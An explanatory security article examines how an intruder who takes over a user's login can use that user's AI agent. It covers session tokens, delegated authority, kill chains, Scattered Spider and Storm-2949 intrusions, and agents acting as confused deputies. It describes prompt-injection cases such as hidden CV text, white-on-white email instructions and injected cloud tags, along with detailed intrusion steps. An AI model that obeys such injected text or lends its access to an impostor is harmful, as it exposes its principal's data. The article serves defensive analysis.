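# When an Attacker Takes Over a User Who Has an AI Agent: Delegated Authority and Lateral Movement

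## What are delegated authority and lateral movement?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, file storage or code systems. It acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, and needs some of the principal's permissions to do so. Those permissions are its delegated authority. For example, if an office worker wants an agent to find last month's invoices and chase late payers, she has to let it read her files and send mail in her name.

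Lateral movement is an older term from network security. Intruders often break into an account or laptop that doesn't hold what they want, and lateral movement is the series of steps they take from there to other systems. Delegated authority and lateral movement are both relevant to identity compromise, in which an attacker gains the ability to act as a legitimate user. Some security researchers argue that if the user has an agent, the intruder can tell it what to fetch instead of moving between systems. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how ordinary logins work.

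### Logins, session tokens and reach

Suppose Maria, a payroll clerk, logs in to her company's file store in the morning. She proves who she is once, perhaps with a password and a code from her phone. The file store then gives her browser a session token, a long random string that the browser sends back with every later request, usually inside a cookie (a small piece of data that a browser keeps for a website). NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards agency's guidelines on digital identity, calls this token a "session secret" and requires possession of it for the session to continue. Without sessions, people would have to present their credentials at every click, and they would look for shortcuts that weaken the proof of identity.

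Many such tokens are bearer tokens. In OAuth, the common standard for letting one application use another on someone's behalf, any party that holds a bearer token can use it without proving that it also holds a cryptographic key (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). The service can check that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, but not who is using it, and the token doesn't change when a thief copies it from Maria's laptop to another machine. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists stolen session cookies as a way to bypass some kinds of multi-factor authentication, since the user has already authenticated for that session.

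Services limit the damage. NIST requires one timeout that ends a session after a fixed period and another that ends it when the user is inactive, and it wants users to log in again periodically in case they have walked away. Some newer schemes tie the session to a device, and a service can also watch for signs of fraud during a session. Between these checks, the file store treats anyone who holds the token as Maria.

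An application that works for Maria usually holds an access token. NIST says a service must not treat the token alone as a sign that she is present, because it may stay valid long after her session has ended and she has left. An agent that runs errands overnight normally uses its token while she is away.

With single sign-on, Maria logs in once to an identity provider, which vouches for her to many services. According to NIST, the session at the provider and the session at each service start and end independently, so closing one leaves the others open. When her session at a service expires, the provider may vouch for her again without another login.

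How much this matters depends on reach, the set of systems and data that an account, token or agent can use. For example, Maria's single sign-on account reaches email, the file store and the payroll system, while the token in her calendar app reaches only the calendar.

### How an agent gets its access

An agent can act under its user's identity or its own. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for trading one token for another, calls the first impersonation and the second delegation.

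In impersonation, the agent has the user's rights within a defined context and is "indistinguishable" from the user there. The clearest example is an agent operating a web browser in which Maria has already logged in. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), South (2025) describes telling such an agent's clicks from the user's as nearly impossible. Impersonation refers to whose name is on the request, not how much the request can obtain. Jones and colleagues note that an impersonating token can cover only certain rights, expire quickly or work only once.

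In delegation the agent keeps its own identity, and everyone involved understands that it is acting for someone else. The server that issues tokens can put both names into one: the user as the subject, and the agent in a field called "act", for actor. South and others call this an on-behalf-of token. Two invented log entries for the same event show the difference. The first records impersonation, the second an on-behalf-of token:

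```
14:02:11  user=maria                        download  salaries.xlsx  allowed
14:02:11  user=maria  actor=office-agent-7  download  salaries.xlsx  allowed
```

The first entry doesn't show whether Maria or her agent downloaded the file, and South reports that services often log agents' calls this way. The second lets an investigator pick out everything the agent did, and it lets an administrator block the agent without locking Maria out of her account.

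But if an intruder took over Maria's session and gave the agent its instructions, the second entry would look exactly the same, because an on-behalf-of token distinguishes the user from the agent but not from someone posing as her.

Many organisations have not got even that far. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys (an API key is in effect a password for software). Several agents or programs may use the same key, so records of its use don't reliably show which one acted. The agent's access also no longer depends on the user's, so an agent on a company-wide key may be able to open things that Maria cannot.

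The standards are unfinished. McGuinness (2026), in the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that building blocks such as the "act" field exist, but there is no consistent profile for representing an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token. Jones and colleagues specify that exchanging one token for another creates no tight link between the two, and each system has to arrange its own way of passing on a cancellation. If a company cancels Maria's token after a break-in, her agent's token may therefore still work.

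### Confused deputies and prompt injection

Security engineers worried about programs that act for other people long before language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* gives the standard example, an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost.

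Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's, and could not keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program, like this compiler, that has legitimate authority and uses it at the prompting of someone who lacks it. An agent with a company-wide key would be a confused deputy if Maria, who isn't allowed to see the board's minutes, asked it to summarise them and it did.

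Hardy's remedy was the capability, a pass that both names a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would use its own pass for the statistics and the user's pass for the debugging output, so the trick with the billing file would fail. Capabilities do little against a stolen identity. When an intruder in Maria's account asks the agent to act, the agent uses Maria's authority, which is correct for a request from Maria, and is mistaken only about who is asking.

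Prompt injection is a different way to mislead an agent. The attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that the screening software approves them for an interview. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the weakness to the models themselves, which do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. The NCSC suggests thinking of such a system as an "inherently confusable deputy".

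One defence the NCSC describes is training models to prioritise real instructions over text in the data that only looks like an instruction. That may help against a hidden line in a CV, but it doesn't help when the attacker is typing in the user's own session, because the model is trained to follow instructions that come through that channel.

### The kill chain and lateral movement

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a 2011 paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, did much to interest defenders in an intruder's intermediate steps. It borrowed the military term "kill chain", divided an intrusion into seven stages, and listed ways to detect, block or hinder the intruder at each stage. The last column of the table below gives the paper's detection methods.

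| Stage | What the intruder does | What might detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Researches and chooses targets | Analysis of visits to the company's website |
| 2. Weaponization | Packs hostile code into a carrier, such as a document | Intrusion detection on the network |
| 3. Delivery | Gets the carrier to the target, for instance by email | An alert user |
| 4. Exploitation | Gets the code to run | Intrusion detection on the machine |
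| 5. Installation | Sets up a back door for lasting access | Intrusion detection on the machine |
| 6. Command and control | Opens a channel from the machine to an outside server | Intrusion detection on the network |
| 7. Actions on objectives | Takes or damages data, or moves on to other systems | Audit logs |

Lateral movement belongs to the seventh stage. The intruder may want the first machine only as a "hop point" to the next. MITRE defines lateral movement as the techniques that adversaries use to enter and control remote systems on a network, and says that reaching the goal often means exploring the network and passing through several systems and accounts. Its list of techniques includes remote desktop connections, misuse of the tools that administrators use to install software, and the use of a stolen access token to open a second cloud service. It also includes internal phishing,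 in which an intruder uses a compromised account to write to its owner's colleagues.

Hutchins and colleagues conclude that a defender can stop an intrusion by breaking any one stage of the chain, because the intruder has to get through them all. They illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery, then studied the attempt and found an exploit that was new to them. The group returned in March with a changed carrier and new delivery infrastructure, and got round the defences that had worked in December. But it reused the exploit, and at least one protective measure still held. By June the defenders had measures in place from the second stage to the sixth. Intruders reuse tools because new ones cost money, so with each extra step they are more likely to repeat something a defender has seen before.

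The argument assumes that the intruder needs every stage. Most of the chain describes hostile software, which an intruder with a working login often doesn't need. CrowdStrike, a large American security company, reports in its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) that 82% of its 2025 detections involved no malware. For these intrusions, the middle rows of the table largely don't apply, so a larger share of the chances to detect the intruder falls in the last row.

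In 2011 an intruder entered Lockheed Martin's network with the valid credentials of a business partner, including the partner's SecurID token, a device for generating login codes. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) quotes the company's director of cybersecurity, Steve Adegbite, as saying that his team "almost missed it" and at first took the intruder for someone new in the department. The team caught on when the intruder tried to pull out data in stages that had nothing to do with the real user's work. Adegbite said that no information was lost, but he was promoting the company's own framework at the time, so his account should be read with some caution. Because the alarm depended on what the intruder went after, an agent that suddenly collected files unrelated to Maria's job could set off a similar one, provided that somebody kept the logs and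 looked at them.

Defenders might have little time to spot an intruder. Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and their first move to another system. If someone enters Maria's account at 9:00 and gets into a second system at 9:29, the breakout time is 29 minutes. That was the average for criminal intrusions that CrowdStrike observed in 2025. The company calls this 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of entry (CrowdStrike, 2026).

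Breakout time, however, measures only intruders who move laterally. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes criminal groups that took over single sign-on accounts by deceiving people over the phone, then stole data from the victims' online business applications. One group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The accounts already had access to the data, so the intruders did not need to move laterally or raise their privileges. The report does not attribute any part of these attacks to an AI agent. But the intruders still had to find their way around each application and choose what to take, and an agent with the same access as its user can do that work on request.

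## How do attackers take over an identity, and what must they do next?

Any organisation that uses logins needs a way to restore access for people who lose theirs. If Maria loses her phone, she can't produce the code that proves who she is, so the IT help desk has to check her identity another way, reset her password and register her new phone. During that call, the security of her account depends on the questions the help desk asks. Attackers exploit this through help-desk social engineering, in which they either call the help desk and pose as Maria or call Maria and pose as the help desk.

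### Posing as an employee

Scattered Spider, a loose, English-speaking group, is the criminal group best known for calling help desks. *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) reports that its members often impersonate employees or contractors so that the help desk grants them access. Krebs links the group to the 2025 attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Harrods and Co-op, for which police arrested four people aged 17 to 20. He also reports an allegation that one of the four took part in the attack that shut down several MGM casinos in September 2023.

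*Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) reports that two key members of the group, Thalha Jubair and Owen Flowers, pleaded guilty in Britain in June 2026 over an intrusion that crippled Transport for London in August 2024. US prosecutors separately accuse Jubair and others of 120 intrusions involving 47 American organisations, and say that victims paid at least $115 million in ransom. According to The Record, in nearly all the attacks in the American complaint, the attackers called the help desk, got a password reset, took over an administrator's account and then stole data. Fortune (2025) reports that one alleged call, in January 2025, went to the help desk of the US federal courts.

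A criminal complaint against another alleged member, Peter Stokes, a 19-year-old citizen of the United States and Estonia, gives more detail. Finnish police arrested him in April 2026, and prosecutors in Chicago unsealed the complaint at the end of June. Its contents are allegations, and Stokes is presumed innocent. According to the Justice Department's *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group “Scattered Spider” Arrested in Finland*, intruders broke into the network of a luxury jewellery retailer in May 2025, stole data and demanded about $8 million. Cardiet (2026), in *The FBI wrote down the Scattered Spider playbook*, goes through the 35-page complaint step by step.

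On or about 12 May, the intruders allegedly called the retailer's help desk from two internet phone numbers, posed as employees, and asked it to reset those employees' passwords and the mobile devices used as a second factor. Within two to three hours they had three accounts. Two were the everyday accounts of IT administrators, who had separate, more powerful credentials for running the company's systems. The intruders used the everyday accounts to obtain those credentials, then used the credentials to reach the platforms that control the company's virtual servers and cloud computing. The Record, citing the complaint, also reports the phone calls, the resets and the later use of higher-level accounts.

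The intruders then installed a legitimate developer tool on one of the retailer's servers. The tool opened a tunnel from the private network to the internet, which gave them a lasting way in and out. Over three days they copied at least 77 gigabytes. They then tried to deploy ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The retailer's security team stopped them and eventually forced them out. The ransom note arrived on 15 May from a mailbox they had taken over, and they asked for $8 million during the negotiations. The retailer paid no ransom but lost at least $2 million to disruption, investigation and repairs.

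A stronger second factor would probably not have kept them out. Cardiet points out that the help desk's reset gives the attacker a new, valid second factor, so the next login looks like an employee using their own phone. She concludes that defenders should watch what an account does after login and look for oddities such as a server opening a tunnel for the first time. Her employer, Vectra AI, sells that kind of monitoring, so she has an interest in the conclusion. But the order of events supports her, because the security team stopped the ransomware only after the attackers had taken the data.

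Attackers can also use a SIM swap, in which they trick a mobile carrier into moving the victim's phone number to a SIM card they hold. Login codes sent by text message then go to the attacker. According to Cardiet, prosecutors say Jubair helped run a channel that sold SIM swaps, and that the channel obtained logins by deceiving carriers' employees.

### Posing as the help desk

In September 2026 Microsoft described a series of intrusions, under way since May, that often began with a call or message to an employee's personal phone. The attacker, posing as the company's IT help desk, said the employee had to update a passkey or another login setting immediately. A passkey is a login key that stays on a person's device and works only with the genuine website. Many companies are encouraging staff to switch to passkeys, so an employee who has just read a memo about them may find the request plausible.

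The passkey was often only a pretext for one of two tricks. In one, the caller sends the employee to a copy of the company's login page that relays everything to the real one. The employee logs in as usual, second factor included, while the attacker captures the password and session token.

The other trick uses the real login page. Many services let people log in on a device without a convenient keyboard, such as a television, by typing a short code on their phone or computer. The attacker starts such a login and gives the employee the code. When the employee enters it on a genuine Microsoft page, they unknowingly approve the attacker's device. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, and the employee can't detect the attack by checking the web address.

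Much of this can happen on a personal phone, so the company's security software may record none of it. Microsoft says the employee's memory of a call or text was sometimes the only evidence of how an intrusion began.

Microsoft also published a timeline of one intrusion. The first login came from a device the company didn't manage, and it passed the second-factor check within a minute. After two minutes the intruder was viewing the list of applications available to the account, and after four, the account's security settings. Between the eleventh and fiftieth minutes, the session requested access to the company's document sites and email, and entered an internal portal for virtual desktops and a business workflow application. The records show which services granted access, but not whether the intruder opened or downloaded any documents. Single sign-on let the intruder reach each service with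 the same identity.

A stolen session eventually ends, so the intruders soon registered their own second factor, such as a new phone number or authenticator app. In one pattern, they seem to have done this days before returning to use the account. If the company resets the password and closes every session, the added factor is not enough by itself to get them back in. But if a session survives or they get the new password, they can pass the next check without the employee.

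The intruders then used software to do much of the searching. It listed the company's users, groups, permissions, document sites and mailboxes through the same interface that ordinary business applications use. Any one of these requests would look normal, so Microsoft advises defenders to look for a single identity that queries many kinds of resource and then starts to retrieve files. In fewer cases, the intruders used a compromised account to send the passkey story to colleagues through Microsoft Teams, a form of internal phishing that MITRE counts as lateral movement.

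Some callers want the employee to approve an application. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response business, describes a campaign in the first half of 2025. Criminals phoned employees and persuaded them to hand over credentials and authorise the criminals' own version of a legitimate business application. In effect, the employees delegated authority to the criminals' software. In several cases the criminals used bulk requests to copy large sets of data, and the victims later received extortion notes.

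### How common these calls are, and how fast intruders move

Mandiant bases its figures on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Among the intrusions whose starting point it could identify, 11% began with voice phishing, which is deception over the phone, whoever places the call. Only attacks on software flaws, known as exploits, were more common, at 32%. Another 9% began with stolen credentials, which attackers can get from password-stealing malware, leaked databases or carelessly stored code. Email phishing fell to 6%, from 22% in 2022.

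In cloud-related compromises, by contrast, voice phishing was the most common way in, at 23%, while exploits accounted for only 6%. An attacker who wants documents from an online service can often get them with an employee's login, without finding a flaw in the service itself. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 59% of the cloud cases, compared with 40% of all its investigations.

Voice phishing began 14% of the intrusions in the Americas, but it wasn't among the three most common methods in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, or in Japan and the Asia-Pacific region. Language may be part of the reason. Cardiet describes the members of Scattered Spider as young, native English speakers who sound like the employees they imitate.

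All these percentages come from Mandiant's own cases. Companies that hire outside investigators have probably suffered serious intrusions, so the percentages may not hold for intrusions in general. CrowdStrike (2026) also found growth, counting twice as many voice-phishing intrusions in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. It also recorded a fifteenfold rise over six months in monthly attempts at the login-code trick. Better AI may make such deception easier, although Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

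Security companies also publish figures for how quickly intrusions unfold. They can seem contradictory, because they measure different things.

| Measure | Starts when | Ends when | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time (CrowdStrike) | A criminal intruder gains access | The intruder first moves to another system | Average 29 minutes; fastest 27 seconds |
| Hand-off time (Mandiant) | The group that breaks in first acts in the victim's systems | A second group's activity first appears there | Median 22 seconds, down from over 8 hours in 2022 |
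| Dwell time (Mandiant) | An intruder gains access | Someone detects the compromise | Median 14 days, up from 11 in 2024 |

The 22-second figure covers only cases in which one criminal group breaks in and another takes over, which made up 9% of Mandiant's incidents in 2025. It does not measure how long a whole attack takes. The first group often delivers the second group's malware automatically as part of the original infection, so the second group has access almost at once but may not use it until later. In 2022 the first group more often had to advertise its access on a criminal forum and wait for a buyer. Unlike an attacker who calls a help desk, these groups tend to spread malware widely, through malicious adverts or fake software downloads, without choosing specific victims.

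Breakout time measures something closer to what an intruder in Maria's account would do. The average has fallen every year since 2021, when it was 98 minutes. But CrowdStrike's case of data theft within four minutes of entry involved no lateral movement. A group CrowdStrike calls Chatty Spider persuaded an employee of an American law firm to give it remote control of a workstation. A firewall blocked its first attempt to send files out, so the group switched to an ordinary online storage service. CrowdStrike's analysts noticed before the theft was complete. The group takes files only from the first computer and the shared folders open to it, and its intrusions often last less than an hour. Presumably a law firm's employees already have access to the documents it wants.

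Median dwell time varied widely by type of case. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. It was 25 days when an outside party such as the police or a security company alerted the organisation, 9 days when the organisation discovered the intrusion itself, and 7 days when the attackers announced themselves, often in a ransom note. About 42% of intrusions were discovered within a week.

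Judging by these figures, many intruders who get past the first half-hour seem to have days to find and copy what they want. The breakout and dwell times shouldn't be added together, though, because they come from different companies that studied different intrusions.

### A worked case: Storm-2949

In May 2026 Microsoft published a detailed account of one such intrusion. Microsoft calls the intruders Storm-2949 and does not name the victim, an organisation that kept its files and main applications in Microsoft's cloud. The intruders wanted as much sensitive data as they could get. They did not use the victim's AI agents, so the case provides a baseline for what an intruder has to do without them.

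#### Taking the accounts

Self-service password reset in Microsoft's cloud lets people who forget their password set a new one after confirming their identity, for instance on their phone. Microsoft concludes with high confidence that Storm-2949 started resets in employees' names and then persuaded those employees to approve the requests. It is unclear exactly what the intruders told them, but Microsoft illustrates the technique with a caller who claims to be from IT support and says the account urgently needs verification.

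Once an employee approved, the intruders could set a new password and remove the phone numbers, email addresses and authenticator apps registered to the account. They then registered an authenticator on their own device. This locked out the real user and let the intruders pass later second-factor checks. They repeated the process with several people, including IT staff and senior managers, so they evidently chose their victims carefully.

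Once inside, they ran a script that searched the organisation's directory for people and applications with useful names or roles. They also tried to add login credentials to an application's own identity, which could have let them keep their access after the organisation recovered the employees' accounts. The account they were using didn't have permission to add them. They kept looking for other applications to use, and took over three more user accounts with fraudulent resets.

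#### Searching the files

The intruders soon turned to the organisation's shared files, especially IT documents about remote access and virtual private networks, which connect outside computers to an internal network. Microsoft thinks they were looking for a route from the cloud accounts to the organisation's own machines.

The attackers then copied files in bulk, in one instance thousands in a single action. They repeated the theft in every account they had taken over, probably because each one gave them access to different folders.

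#### Getting into the main application

Some of the stolen accounts also had administrative rights over parts of the organisation's cloud systems. The intruders' main target there was a web application that held sensitive data, but their first attempts failed, probably because of network restrictions. They then tried the smaller applications around it, such as those that handled logins, and used an employee's administrative rights to break into several. None of these held the data they wanted or gave them a way into the main application.

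The secrets store, a service where an organisation keeps the passwords and keys its programs use to connect to one another, was more useful. One of the compromised employees had owner's rights over a store connected to the main application. Within four minutes, the intruders changed the store's access settings and read dozens of secrets, including details for connecting to databases. Microsoft believes the login for the main application was among those secrets. The intruders got into the application, changed its password to keep control, and began copying its data.

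They took data from other systems at the same time. They changed a database's firewall rules so they could reach it, then logged in with credentials from the secrets store. Afterwards they deleted those rules, apparently to hide what they had done. They also opened several large storage accounts to their own internet addresses, obtained the access keys and spent days downloading the contents with a script.

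#### The virtual machines

The virtual machines don't seem to have held much of the data the intruders were after. The intruders used their administrative rights to create a new administrator's account on one machine, then tried to read the secrets store using the machine's own identity, but it didn't have permission. On several machines they disguised and installed a legitimate remote-control tool, tried to switch off parts of the antivirus software, and deleted logs. They also found some certificates and searched shared files for passwords.

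Microsoft's security software raised alerts throughout the incident, and the company says they helped analysts piece the activity together. The intruders still copied data from the file stores, the main application, the database and the storage accounts. Microsoft sells the software and presents the case as evidence of its value.

The table sorts the main steps by what they were for. Several served more than one purpose.

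| Purpose | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find data | Search the directory for useful people and applications | Helped to identify further targets |
| Find data | Look through the files open to each account | Thousands of files, including guides to remote access |
| Find data | Explore the smaller web applications | Little of value |
| Gain access | Reset employees' passwords by deception | Several accounts, then three more |
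| Gain access | Try to enter the main application directly | Failed |
| Gain access | Read the secrets store with an employee's rights | Dozens of secrets, probably including the main application's login |
| Gain access | Loosen network restrictions on the database and storage | Large-scale theft |
| Gain access | Try to read the secrets store as a virtual machine | Failed |
| Keep access | Replace the victims' second factors | Shut out the real users |
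| Keep access | Try to add credentials to an application's identity | Failed |
| Keep access | Change the main application's password | Kept control of the application |
| Keep access | Install a remote-control tool on virtual machines | A further way in, but little data |

Storm-2949 relied mostly on permissions that the victims already had. Microsoft notes that ordinary administrative features can achieve much the same as traditional lateral movement, often with fewer signs of an attack. Because those permissions were limited, the intruders could not add credentials to the application's identity or read the secrets store while acting as a virtual machine. Network restrictions also seem to have protected the main application at first. But one employee's rights over the secrets store were enough to get around them, because the application accepted the stolen login from anyone.

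The group that attacked the law firm could start copying files from the first computer it reached. Storm-2949 wanted data that its first accounts could not open directly, so it had to collect more accounts and passwords. It also had to learn how an unfamiliar organisation worked, and it spent much of its effort finding out where the data was and who could open it. Several of the places it searched were of little use.

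## What changes when the compromised user has an agent?

An intruder who takes over a user's login gets access to everything it opens, including the user's AI agent. The intruder can then ask the agent where things are instead of searching for them, as groups like Storm-2949 have had to. Security writers disagree about how much this changes, partly because many are thinking of a different attack.

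### Three routes to an agent's authority

An attacker can log in as Maria, the agent's user, and give the agent instructions, steal the tokens it uses, or plant instructions in something it reads. Only the first is a takeover of her identity, and it is the subject here.

This attacker opens the agent in Maria's session and types a request. The agent carries it out with its own tokens, which the attacker never needs to see. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps the tokens for a user's connected services in a central vault, and its software fetches them when a request requires them. Anyone who can make requests as Maria can therefore use those tokens.

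In token theft, the attacker copies a token or key and uses it without going through the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance co-written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that this can happen when organisations never change an agent's keys, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. The thief also bypasses any limits on the agent's behaviour, such as training to refuse harmful requests. An intruder who works through Maria's agent still faces those limits, but an agent would rarely refuse to summarise payroll files for a payroll clerk.

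Prompt injection requires no login. In *Agentic AI security*, a post for the email-security company Mimecast, Garruba describes emails that hide instructions for inbox-monitoring agents in white text on a white background.

A defence against one of these attacks may not stop another. Claude Tag, a feature in public beta, lets people use Claude in channels in Slack, a workplace chat service. If Maria has connected her own email or calendar, Claude uses those connections only for her requests. Anthropic designed Claude to treat colleagues' messages and the web pages it reads as information, and not to follow instructions in them. Neither protection stops an intruder logged in as Maria, and when Claude asks for her approval, the request appears on the intruder's screen.

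Much of the writing on "AI lateral movement" is about prompt injection. For example, research by the security company Orca on "AI-induced lateral movement", as summarised by NHI Mgmt Group, describes attackers who hide instructions in ordinary data fields and wait for an agent to read them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, lists four threats: a confused deputy misled by injected content, a stolen token, an injection that widens an agent's permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. It doesn't list an intruder who has logged in as the user. The study also proposes making every agent's authority cryptographically traceable to a human's grant, but like an on-behalf-of token, that wouldn't expose an intruder in Maria's account.

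### What security writers say changes

The boldest claim is that an attacker who compromises an agent no longer has to work through the stages of an intrusion. Reco, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, makes this claim in an article published in March on the security news site The Hacker News (2026). The article lists six stages: initial access, persistence (keeping that access), reconnaissance, lateral movement, privilege escalation and exfiltration (getting the data out). Reco argues that the attacker inherits at once what an intruder would normally go through those stages to get. The agent has permissions in several applications, and its activity history shows where the data is. It also moves data between those applications every day, so a theft looks like routine work.

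Reco discusses a compromised agent, not a compromised user. Its main example is OpenClaw, an agent with malicious add-ons in its public marketplace and a software flaw that let attackers take it over. Someone who has only stolen Maria's login would probably get the map and the permissions but less of the cover, because Reco assumes that the attacker follows the agent's existing routine. Requests unrelated to Maria's work could still stand out, as the intruder's did at Lockheed Martin.

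Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026) describes how an intruder can use a stolen account with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from the user's work files, email and chats. Before AI assistants, an intruder would browse the company's document sites for folders with names like "Finance" or "Board", search the mailbox for words like "confidential", or run scripts to map what the account could open. With Copilot, the intruder types a question and gets a summary drawn from everything the user can access. Varonis gives the example of a board presentation three levels deep in a document site, which an intruder might never have found by hand.

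Schneider, who advises companies on securing agents, thinks lateral movement continues but the agent now performs it (*AI agents as attack pivots*, 2026). He sorts lateral movement into three classes. In network-based movement, an intruder moves between machines, for example over remote desktop connections. In identity-based movement, the intruder steals credentials or tokens and uses them across services. In "agent-mediated lateral movement", the agent moves between systems over connections it already has, and the attacker steers it with ordinary language.

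Schneider argues that moving through an agent differs from identity-based movement, even though the agent uses credentials to log in to other services. In identity-based movement the attacker acquires the credentials, whereas here the attacker "never touches the credentials" and instead misleads the software that decides how to use them. He regards the agent as a confused deputy. That description fits his cases, which include an attack on the coding assistant Cline that could start from the title of a public bug report, and a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in the descriptive tags of cloud servers.

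The reply works for prompt injection, but only half of it applies to an intruder in Maria's account. That intruder began by acquiring her credentials, which is how Schneider defines identity-based movement. Only the later steps match his new class, because the agent connects to other services with tokens that the intruder hasn't stolen. He is right that those connections still take place, and this matters for defence because the payroll system receives a request from the agent and can record or refuse it.

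Other writers think agents change little. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, a TechRadar opinion piece, argues that agents amplify existing risks through inherited access. Cosgrove is Mimecast's chief marketing officer. The company's chief executive, Ranjan Singh, agrees in an interview with Jackson (2026), *Mimecast CEO*. Singh says that users were giving up their credentials long before AI, that 90% of risk is still tied to users, and that agents extend this threat without creating a new category. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, a trade press article, makes a similar case about Copilot, which uses existing permissions.

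Varonis also partly shares this view, calling oversharing "the real vulnerability". In its view, Copilot only lets people search what the company had already left open, such as folders from old projects or document sites shared with every employee.

Most of these accounts come from vendors, whose diagnoses tend to match their products. Reco, which sells agent monitoring, says companies can't see what their agents are doing. Varonis sells software that removes excess permissions, and Mimecast sells software that scores how risky each user is. They may still be right, but none of them supports the general claim with a measured comparison of intrusions with and without an agent. A simple example can at least show where each of them is right.

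### Maria's five systems

Suppose Maria uses five systems at work. She logs in to her email, the company's file store, the team chat and the payroll system through single sign-on. The fifth system, an outside pension provider's website, has its own login. Months ago she connected her agent to all five. She also logs in to the agent through single sign-on, and the agent holds a separate token for the pension site.

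An intruder now takes over that account. They can open four systems straight away without the agent. They can't open the pension site themselves, but they can ask the agent for the pension records, and it fetches them with its own token.

The attacker could already open the other four systems (Maria's email, files, chats and payroll records) but didn't know what was in them. The agent can also search all four together and report what it finds, so the attacker doesn't have to.

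These two benefits, added reach and saved search, are easy to mix up. Let *U* be the set of systems that the stolen login opens by itself, and *A* the set that the agent can open. Then:

- the added reach is *A* \ *U*, the systems that the agent can open and the login cannot;
- the saved search within the login's own reach covers *A* ∩ *U*, the systems that both can open;
- anything outside *A* ∪ *U* still requires lateral movement.

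In Maria's case *U* has four members and *A* has five, so the added reach is one system and the saved search covers four.

The agent's access to the pension site may matter less than it seems, because an intruder who controls Maria's mailbox could perhaps have reset her password there anyway, unless the site demanded a second factor. On the other hand, the agent's token may grant more access than Maria intended. Anthropic notes that when a connected service doesn't specify which permissions it needs, Claude may request a broader set than the connection requires. If Maria only wanted reminders of filing deadlines, her agent might still be able to read every employee pension record that she can.

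How much an agent helps an intruder search depends on the system. An intruder who wants salaries hardly needs help finding them in a payroll system, but help is much more useful in a file store with thousands of badly named folders. Scripts can already list files and permissions quickly, as they did in the intrusions that Microsoft described in September 2026. An agent also reads the documents and picks out the ones that answer the intruder's question.

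The agent may also answer wrongly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that language models can produce plausible but false answers when they lack the relevant knowledge, and that agents with access to real data may still fall back on what the model has learned. Maria would probably notice if her agent named the wrong pension provider, but an intruder new to her account probably wouldn't, and might have to open the original documents to check.

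All three views describe part of this case. Varonis is right about the search. Mimecast's executives are right about the four systems the login already opened, since the agent gave the intruder no new permission there. The pension site fits Schneider's description better, because Maria always had access to it but her single sign-on account didn't until the agent connected the two.

### Agents with narrower access

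If the company allows Maria's agent to use only her email and the team chat, the agent gives the intruder no access beyond what Maria's account already provides. It can search only those two systems for the intruder. The intruder can still open the file store and the payroll system, but has to search them without the agent's help, and cannot get into the pension site.

Companies can already set limits like these. Anthropic lets administrators choose which groups of employees may connect Claude to a service, and whether Claude can only read data there or also change it. These settings can narrow an agent's access but can't give it more than the connected service permits.

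But they don't narrow Maria's own access. If her agent can read the payroll system but not change it, an intruder can't use the agent to redirect someone's salary to a new bank account. If Maria herself is allowed to change bank details, though, the intruder can open the payroll system as Maria and make the change by hand.

### Agents with wider access than their users

An intruder in Maria's account may reach more than she can if the agent has rights she lacks. Suppose the finance department shares one agent that runs on its own service account, a login that belongs to software rather than a person. The account opens the same four company systems as Maria's login, plus the contracts archive and the board's papers, which she can't open herself. If the agent doesn't check who is asking, the intruder can use it to reach the archive and the papers.

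*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent that helps developers across a company and uses company-wide credentials, so they can ask it for source code they couldn't open themselves. If an attacker takes over one developer's account, the agent follows the attacker's instructions too, "expanding the scope of what a compromised account can do". The scenario is illustrative. The paper's experiment tests other problems, such as instructions hidden in files, and doesn't include a stolen account.

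*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) classifies this misuse of an agent's wider rights as a confused-deputy attack. A dishonest employee could make the same request without a stolen login. For an intruder, the attack means that even a junior employee's account may be worth taking over.

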